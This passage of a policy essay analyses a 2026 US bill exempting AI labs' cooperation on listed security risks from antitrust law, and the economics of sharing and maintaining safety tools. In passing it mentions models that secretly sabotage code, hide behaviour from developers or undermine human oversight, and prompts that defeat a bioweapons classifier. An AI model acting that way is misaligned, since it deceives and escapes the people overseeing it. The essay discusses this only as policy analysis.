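It is still a weak substitute for common thresholds or agreed pacing. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will hire their auditors before the minimum standards exist. The deadlines concern auditors and internal controls, so a company could meet all of them and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. The six companies could try to close this gap by promising one another to hold back any model that failed an audit, but the administration's encouragement would not protect them from antitrust liability, just as official approval did not protect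 the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

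## The 2026 antitrust exemption bill: the conditions for protected cooperation

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. Unlike the White House Accord, the bill would change what AI companies may lawfully promise one another. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law: exchanging information or assistance about certain serious AI risks, and agreeing to delay or limit a model after notifying the Department of Justice.

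The bill covers much more than distillation, though its sponsors mainly talk about distillation by Chinese labs. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery that such labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

### The risks and the two exemptions

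Both exemptions apply only to six listed risks. One is theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security. The others are substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or stop it; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and security holes that create one of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries.

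The exemption would not cover joint work on many safety tools. Two labs studying together whether models secretly sabotage code would probably qualify, because sabotage can weaken a developer's control over its models. Labs studying why chatbots flatter distressed users would not qualify, nor would companies working together on most of ROOST's child safety software.

The exchange exemption covers information and "assistance", which the bill defines to include software, hardware, data and staff. A lab could therefore give a competitor an unpublished classifier that detects requests about biological weapons, along with the prompts that get past it, and lend an engineer to install it. The exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

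The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has a similar list of exclusions but also rules out exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive plans. The AI bill omits both. The first omission may be because labs have to compare customer accounts to fight distillation. The second is harder to justify, because competitors should not normally discuss plans such as release schedules. Labs that did so would still have to show that they did it only to deal with a covered risk.

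Under the delay exemption, labs could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before acting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need to wait for a reply or get approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. In the earlier example of two labs whose models had both failed a sabotage test, each could promise the other to fix its model before release, so neither would lose $30 million of business by being the only one to delay.

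Just Security describes a more immediate use for the exemption. An executive order called for labs to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. If several labs were willing to give the government 90 days, each might fear losing two months of sales to competitors that gave only 30. With the exemption, they could agree on 90. They could also agree to offer new models only to trusted customers at first, because a lab that does this alone does little to prevent distillation if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone.

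The department would have to keep the notice of a delay secret, unlike the notice of a joint research venture, and could use it only to seek an injunction. Customers might therefore never learn that their suppliers had agreed to hold back a better product. Companies that reached an understanding through public statements alone, as the plaintiffs allege in *Buist v. Anthropic*, could not use the exemption, because they would not have notified the department first.

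The two exemptions also differ on boycotts, which only the exchange exemption excludes. That exemption protects labs when they compare records of suspicious accounts, and each lab can then decide for itself to close the accounts. But if the labs agree that they will all close them, and a court considers the agreement a boycott, the exemption doesn't protect it. The labs might instead rely on the delay exemption, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI, provided they sent notice first.

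### What a company would have to prove

A company that claims either exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the conduct to have other purposes. The company must show that its account is more likely true than not, which is the usual standard in civil cases.

This condition would probably be hardest to meet for delays. In the earlier example, where two labs each saved $20 million in computing costs by delaying together, a plaintiff would argue that saving money was a substantial part of the purpose. The labs would want records showing that a model had failed a test, that the delay was no longer than the repair required, and that safety staff rather than the sales department had asked for it.

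A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The bill does not list acceptable controls, but a cautious lab might let only its safety team open the files, log who opens them, and forbid the team to share them with the engineers who train its products. A recipient that violates either requirement loses its exemption, but on the bill's wording, a supplier that acted properly keeps its own.

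The exemption is an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise and prove after being sued. A judge can seldom accept such a defence at the start of a case, when the court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. A lab with a valid defence might therefore have to hand over years of internal messages before winning. Just Security presents the burden of proof as one of several safeguards that make abuse highly unlikely. The burden probably deters abuse, but it also makes the exemption less useful to a general counsel who worries more about being sued than about losing.

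The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction against conduct that meets every condition, if the conduct would otherwise violate antitrust law. The Attorney General would have to show that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, if American labs agreed to stop training for six months when a Chinese lab was four months behind, the Attorney General could argue that the pause would give China a dangerous lead. Private plaintiffs couldn't make this argument against an exempt agreement.

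A company that fails to prove that it qualifies for the exemption is in the same legal position as it would be without the bill. The plaintiff still has to prove an unreasonable restraint of trade, and if it succeeds, the usual treble damages apply. Two labs building a tool together could reduce that risk by also registering the project as a joint research venture.

### An interpretability tool that also speeds up training

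The tool in the earlier hypothetical shows why a model deceives its users, but it also shows which training data a model learns the most from. Suppose lab A now gives the tool privately to lab B and claims the exchange exemption.

The tool has to relate to a covered risk. If the deception could help a model hide its behaviour from its developer, the labs can say it threatens human oversight. If the model merely exaggerates the quality of products it recommends, they would have trouble linking the deception to any of the listed risks.

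Exclusive purpose is harder to judge. Suppose B's staff run the tool 1,000 times, 970 times to study deception and 30 times to choose training data. Only 3% of the runs have another purpose, which a court might well call insubstantial. But if those 30 runs save B $20 million in computing costs, they may be worth more to B than the other 970. The bill doesn't specify whether a court should count runs or money.

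The definition refers to purposes, not effects. If A shares the tool to reduce deception, and both labs regard the training method as an unwanted side effect, the exchange could qualify even though the side effect is valuable. A court would look for evidence of what the labs wanted. Their case would be damaged by a message in which B's head of training asks for the tool, or by a contract in which B pays a price that makes sense only if it plans to train models faster.

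B's 30 runs would be a problem even if they were an insubstantial part of the exchange, because a recipient has to use the assistance for a security purpose and the bill doesn't explicitly allow minor exceptions. A could avoid most of the problem by removing the part of the tool that ranks training data. If that part can't be separated from the rest, B would need to keep the results away from its training team, although its safety researchers would still know them.

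Some uses have both purposes. B might use the tool to train a model that deceives people less, which reduces a covered risk and also makes the model easier to sell. If a court treated every commercial benefit as a separate purpose, almost no useful safety work would qualify. A sensible court would probably allow benefits that follow directly from reducing the risk, but the labs could not be certain until somebody had litigated the question.

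Faster training endangers the exemption, but it would help the labs under the rule of reason, because courts applying that rule count it as a benefit to competition. Transferring the tool, by itself, restrains nobody and would probably be lawful without the bill. A promise by B to use the tool only for safety work would probably be lawful too, and the bill effectively requires B to limit its use in this way.

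If A publishes the tool instead, it needs no exemption. It does not have to show that safety was its only purpose, and B does not need internal controls or a reason for downloading the tool. B and every other developer can use it to choose training data from the first day. The bill would therefore set conditions on giving the tool to one competitor, while A could still give it to all of them without conditions. That makes sense as antitrust policy, since publication doesn't bring rivals together in private. But if the aim is to limit capability diffusion, publication should face the stricter conditions, because it gives the tool to more developers.

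### Exemption, guidance or government-run talks

Supporters of the bill argue that agency guidance cannot give labs enough certainty. A Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors cites cybersecurity as an example. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained cautious, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it protected companies from private lawsuits and state-law claims, which the agencies' statement could not do.

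The 2015 law is a better precedent for exchanging information than for delays. It protects companies that tell one another about attacks, and customers seldom lose anything when they do. It has no equivalent of the delay exemption, under which competitors could agree to sell less. Senator Schiff's office (2026) wrote in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* that the bill "tracks" the earlier law, a description that is much more accurate for the exchanges than for the delays.

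The announcement listed 14 endorsements, from safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute and from industry associations. Google was the only leading AI lab on the list. Google's statement emphasised sharing information about threats and working together on standards and benchmarks, and did not mention delays.

Others have asked for narrower or different help. In a March Lawfare article, Nicholas Felstead suggested either adding safe harbours to existing laws or copying the cybersecurity exemption. Felstead later wrote that agreed pauses needed a carefully built mechanism and that AI labs should not get a general exemption from antitrust law. During the agencies' inquiry into replacing their withdrawn guidelines, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the FTC, were among those that asked for guidance on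 AI security work.

The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, opposes safe harbours. Safe harbours are difficult to write because they have to define in advance what companies may do. If the definition is too broad, companies can fit harmful agreements inside it, and if it is too narrow, it protects only conduct that was already safe.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. One panellist noted that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that new technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. That flexibility is a disadvantage for a lab planning a multi-year project, as the sudden withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed. A third panellist thought the labs had already shown that they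 lacked the right incentives, and that Congress should regulate them directly.

The panel answered a question about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities, so its answers are better evidence against the delay exemption than against the exchange exemption, which the question didn't mention.

The Trump administration's criticism has the same focus. Godoy reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of AI companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, and complained that they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He also noted that the president would decide AI policy. In October, according to Law360, the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out.

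This objection has some force against the delay exemption. A delay alone does little to protect the four leading labs, because a smaller rival may catch up if they agree to wait three months. But if they also persuade the government to require expensive tests of every new model, the smaller rival has to pay for the tests while the leaders face less pressure from one another. The July bill contains no such requirement, and smaller developers could use its exemptions too.

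The administration is more sympathetic to cooperation against distillation, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against it. That month Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, tried to combine the two positions. He wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His division would receive the notices of agreed delays if the bill passed.

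Some critics accept that labs need to talk but don't want them to set the terms. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. An article in Lawfare favours a self-regulatory body with compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight, all of which the Frontier Model Forum lacks.

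Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides one possible legal basis for government-run talks. It lets the president bring competitors together to develop a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. A government official chairs the meetings, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

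Labs would have less freedom in such talks than under the bill, because they would need the government's invitation to begin and its approval of the result before they could rely on the defence. But an official in the room could object as soon as somebody mentioned prices or launch dates. Under the bill, the department might first learn of a problem from a notice written by the labs' lawyers or, in the case of an exchange, might never learn of it. The weakness of the process is that it depends on the president, and this administration has shown little interest in helping the labs slow down.

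### The bill in Congress

One of the bill's two possible routes is as separate legislation, S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. Both versions went to their chambers' judiciary committees on the day they were introduced (FastDemocracy 2026; PolicySoup 2026), and neither appears to have left committee by early December 2026.

The other route is the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Latta filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* to add an earlier wording of the exemption to the House defence bill. That version protected exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating strategies to delay AI. The July bill goes further by explicitly letting companies "enter into agreements" to delay.

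*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, and the debate over Amodei's essay had made any exemption for AI companies more controversial. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Its leaders could compromise by keeping the exchange exemption and dropping the one for delays, since most of the criticism concerns slowdowns.

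### What would change for a lab deciding whether to publish

The exemption would change little for most of the tools that labs now publish. Two labs that write a test framework together already have fairly good legal protection. To claim the exemption, they would have to document their purpose and show that the framework dealt with one of the six risks. A lab that writes and publishes the framework on its own avoids this work.

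The exemption would matter more for material that labs keep secret, such as prompts that defeat a biology classifier or records of suspicious accounts. A lab could share these with a competitor with less legal risk. Because labs would not have published this material anyway, the bill would increase private sharing without reducing publication.

Some tools fall between these cases. A lab may hesitate to publish an interpretability tool because it could speed up everyone's training, yet want a few competitors to use it against deception. Today its lawyers may find publication easier to approve than a private exchange. The exemption would let the lab share the tool privately and insist on controls. University researchers would lose access to a tool they might otherwise have had, but fewer developers would learn how to train stronger models. Such tools are probably a small share of all releases,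 although they may include some of the most important ones.

The delay exemption would make the largest legal difference, but it would hardly affect the choice between publishing and cooperating, because a lab cannot get a binding promise from a competitor by publishing. It would also protect the labs only in the United States, so an agreement that delayed a model for European customers could still violate EU competition law.

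If both exemptions passed, a lab with an ordinary safety tool would have almost as much reason to publish it alone as it has now. The labs most likely to change their behaviour are those with a tool too useful for training models to be released widely, or with a model they would hold back if they were sure others would do the same.

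## How each arrangement affects investment in safety tools

An exemption would let labs do more together, but someone would still have to pay for the work. Suppose a safety tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. Its total value to them would be $20 million, twice what it costs. But a lab that built it alone would lose $6 million, so none does.

Publication doesn't solve this problem. A lab that built the tool and published it would give the other four labs $16 million in benefits but would still be $6 million worse off.

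A joint venture can get a safety tool funded. If the five labs pay $2 million each, each comes out $2 million ahead. The agreement works best if it takes effect only once all five have signed, because a lab that refuses then loses that gain. If four labs would go ahead anyway at $2.5 million each and publish the result, the fifth does better to wait and download the tool for free. The four could prevent this by restricting the tool to paying members, but then university researchers and small developers couldn't use it either.

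A government can also build the tool itself, because it considers the benefit to everyone, or make the labs pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that safety research is probably undersupplied because much of its benefit goes to others and its costs are fixed and upfront. A law requiring AI firms to join a mutual insurer, which its members own, would in effect make them join a venture for safety research.

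The problem disappears if one lab needs the tool anyway. Suppose the tool costs $10 million to build and lab A values it at $12 million. A gains $2 million by building it, even if nobody else uses it. Inspect and Petri both began as tools that their makers wanted for their own tests. Once A has built the tool, publishing it costs only the support A gives outside users and any advantage it loses to competitors. If these come to $3 million, A will publish when it expects to get more than that back. But a law that forced A to publish could stop it from building the tool, because if A expected nothing back from publishing, it would lose $1 million on the whole project.

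Open release therefore works well for tools that at least one lab wants enough to fund, but poorly for tools that many labs would find moderately useful, such as a set of safety tests translated into forty languages.

Companies that charge for safer models have a milder version of the same problem, because they at least earn fees, which a lab that gives its tool away does not. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of everyday accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and the supplier gains from making the model safer only through the fees it can negotiate. It may therefore spend too little on safety, even from the industry's point of view.

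### Research that leaks to a rival

The example assumes that a lab either builds a tool or doesn't. In a well-known economics paper, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) instead modeled how much research competitors do when some of it leaks. They compared two rivals that decide separately how much research to do with two that decide jointly. In both cases, the rivals then compete for customers.

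Each firm does an amount of research x, which lowers its own cost per unit by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover rate β lies between 0, where nothing leaks, and 1, where the rival benefits just as much. Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last. M is the demand margin, the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the original cost per unit, and b is how much the price falls when the firms sell one more unit. Each firm's research is then

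separate decisions: x = M(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint decisions: x = M(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The table uses M = 10, γ = 2 and b = 1. In the model, β is strictly between 0 and 1, so the first and last rows are limiting cases.

| Spillover rate β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Fall in each firm's unit cost, separate | Fall in each firm's unit cost, joint |
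|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

Joint decisions raise research only when β is more than one half. Suppose firm A does one more unit of research, which lowers its own costs by 1 and firm B's by β. In this model, a fall in B's costs raises B's sales twice as much as an equal fall in A's costs reduces them, so the overall effect on B is proportional to 2β − 1. At β = 0.2 this is −0.6, so A's research hurts B, and firms that decide jointly do less research because they take that harm into account. At β = 0.8 it is +0.6, so A's research helps B, and firms that decide jointly do more because they count a benefit that A ignores when it decides alone.

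Deciding jointly raises each firm's profit in both extreme cases, from 10.2 to 12.5 when nothing leaks and from 16.3 to 20 when everything does. Rivals may therefore welcome a joint project that reduces research, because it saves them the expense of trying to outdo each other. Customers buy less in the first case, where total sales fall from 8.6 to 7.5, and more in the second, where sales rise from 8.6 to 12. If the firms also agreed on how much to sell, research in the second case would rise further, to 5, but sales would drop from 12 to 10.

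Firms can sometimes do less research and benefit just as much. When they decide separately, full spillover halves each firm's research, but each firm's costs still fall by 2.9, the same as without spillover, because it can use everything its rival discovers. Similarly, if labs published all their safety tools, each might build fewer and still have as many to use.

In a 1990 correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin added that members of a research agreement usually learn more from each other than outsiders do. With the same numbers and a β of 0.2, each firm does 2.6 units of research when the firms decide separately and 1.6 when they decide jointly. But if the joint venture also leads its members to share more, raising β to 0.8, each does 3.1. A venture whose members hide their best work from each other could therefore produce less research than the firms would separately.

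Firms can also do joint and private research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a model in which what firms learn from a joint project also makes their private research more productive. In the model, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of total research, and the share rises with the spillover rate.

### Where safety tools differ from the model

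D'Aspremont and Jacquemin assume that the spillover rate is set by the industry and is the same for both firms. But a lab chooses whether to publish, and publishing increases what its competitors learn from it without increasing what it learns from them.

Suppose firm A publishes all its research and firm B publishes nothing, with the other numbers as before. A's research falls from 2.9 to 0.7 because much of the benefit now goes to B, and B's research rises to 4.3. A's profit falls from 10.2 to 4.1, while B's more than doubles, to 23. No firm in this model would choose A's position, so the model must leave out something that matters to the labs that do publish.

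Many safety tools don't make a competitor's product much cheaper or better. Publishing a new test for sabotage won't help a competitor undercut the company that developed it, although some interpretability tools may also help the competitor train stronger models.

A lab may also gain when its competitors are safer. Suppose an accident at lab B would cost lab A $40 million in lost customers and new regulation, and A's tool would reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. Publishing the tool saves A an expected $4 million, which is more than the $3 million the tool cost in the earlier example. This motive is probably strongest for the largest labs, which have the most to lose if the public turns against the whole industry.

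Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an extreme version of this idea, in which three labs all lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. But the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan examines, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain.

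These figures are only illustrative. Gan fixes each lab's spending on safety, so the model can't show whether publishing would change that spending. It does suggest that a good safety tool may reduce risk by less than its developers expect, and the same would be true of a tool the labs built together.

### Why firms give away what they have built

Companies gave away useful inventions long before AI labs did. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, asked when this pays for a firm that has invented something for its own use. Suppose the invention is worth v to the firm if it stays secret. If the firm publishes it, others improve it and raise its value by a fraction m, but a competitor benefits too. The firm's payoff from publishing is

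(1 + m)v(1 − rg) − c

where r measures how much a competitor's gain hurts the firm, g is how useful the invention is to the competitor compared with its inventor, and c is the cost of adopting the improved version. Both r and g lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a firm has a tool worth 10 that others would improve by half, with an adoption cost of 1. If competition is weak (r = 0.2) and the tool suits everyone equally (g = 1), publishing is worth 15 × 0.8 − 1 = 11, more than the 10 from keeping it secret, so the firm publishes. If competition is stronger (r = 0.5), publishing is worth only 6.5 and the firm keeps the tool secret. But if the tool is only half as useful to the competitor (g = 0.5), publishing at that same level of competition is worth 10.25, which is slightly better than secrecy. A government institute that sells no models has an r of zero, so even modest improvements from outsiders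 make publication worthwhile.

Harhoff and colleagues mainly considered improvements made by a manufacturer, but their model also works if other users supply them. There is some evidence that they do. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, found that outside users tested the software and suggested improvements, while academic groups contributed significant additions to the frameworks they used.

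A publisher may also want to influence what the rest of the industry uses. IBM was the first company to develop a process for making chips with copper instead of aluminium connections. The process needed special equipment, which suppliers would build only if they could also sell it to other chipmakers. Harhoff and colleagues describe how IBM gradually revealed more of the process to make it the industry standard, but only after establishing a lead.

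Secrecy is often worth less than it seems, because it doesn't last. Harhoff and colleagues cite a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, which found that competitors generally learned the details of a new product within about a year. Firms with similar inventions may race to publish, since the first version that others adopt can become the standard. In their model, two firms sometimes both publish even though both would earn more if neither did. The public benefits from this competition, and a joint venture that chose one tool in advance would eliminate it.

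Lerner and Tirole (2002) explain in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that a company should openly release software it could have sold only when this raises its profits on a related product by more than it loses in software sales. Companies are most tempted to do this when they are too small to compete in the software market or have fallen behind. AI labs make most of their money from models, so publishing an evaluation framework costs them few sales and may make customers trust their models more. A startup whose only product is a safety classifier has much less reason to publish it.

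These motives don't necessarily lead labs to publish the tools that would most reduce risk. A lab has little commercial reason to release a test that makes its best model look dangerous, no matter how useful the test would be to others.

### Who maintains a tool after its release

A published tool needs bug fixes, documentation and updates for new models. Nobody appears to have measured how well developers maintain AI safety tools in general, but judging by other open-source software, volunteers probably won't do all of this work.

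Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers contribute to open-source software partly to build a reputation, which draws them towards difficult, visible problems and away from documentation or compatibility with old versions. An institute meant to get such work done for the programming language Perl failed. A few people also tend to do most of the work. An earlier study of the web server Apache found that the top 15 developers made 83–91% of the changes.

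Publishing code doesn't guarantee that outsiders will help develop it. In 1998 Netscape released part of its browser's code, and outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the first year. The parts of the program were too closely connected for outsiders to work on one at a time, and developers doubted Netscape's commitment to keeping the code open. Lerner and Tirole also warn that contributors may leave a project too early when it becomes less popular. This could be a serious problem for a test of a rare danger, which may be important even if few people run it.

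Some companies hand their software to a nonprofit foundation, partly to attract contributors and reduce their own costs. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which studied such donations, cautions that they may not attract contributions. The best evidence comes from PyTorch, software for building AI models, control of which Meta transferred to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named a governing board with members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of them direct competitors.

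PyTorch was already open source, so the transfer changed who controlled the software but not who could use it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, found that participation by outside companies then rose by about 25%. The increase came from chipmakers, which have to invest in making their chips work with PyTorch and had reason to fear that Meta would use its control against them. Companies that only used PyTorch did not contribute more. Meta's own participation rose at first and then dropped.

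The 25% gain was small relative to the total number of code changes. Meta made over 70% of all changes during the period studied, while the 72 main outside companies made about 7%. If those companies made 25% more changes, the total would rise by less than 2%, and a 3% fall in Meta's contributions would cancel that out.

Anthropic's transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs gives developers that distrusted Anthropic's control more reason to contribute, but it may not do the same for organisations that only use the tool to run audits. If Anthropic also did less work on it, Petri could become more independent but less well maintained.

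Even a popular project needs continued support from companies. The PyTorch Foundation writes that its automated testing of new code "would not be sustainable" without engineers, hardware and expertise from companies such as Meta, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia. These companies' products depend on PyTorch. Few safety tools matter as much to any company's sales, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals are already short of time.

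Maintenance can therefore bring back the problem that the original release avoided. Suppose lab A published a tool but has since replaced it with a private one. Maintaining the public version costs $1 million a year, and that version is still worth $600,000 a year to each of five other labs. None of them would pay for maintenance alone, even though the tool is worth $3 million a year to them together. They could each pay a nonprofit such as ROOST $200,000 a year to maintain it. This would be a joint arrangement, though one with little antitrust risk.
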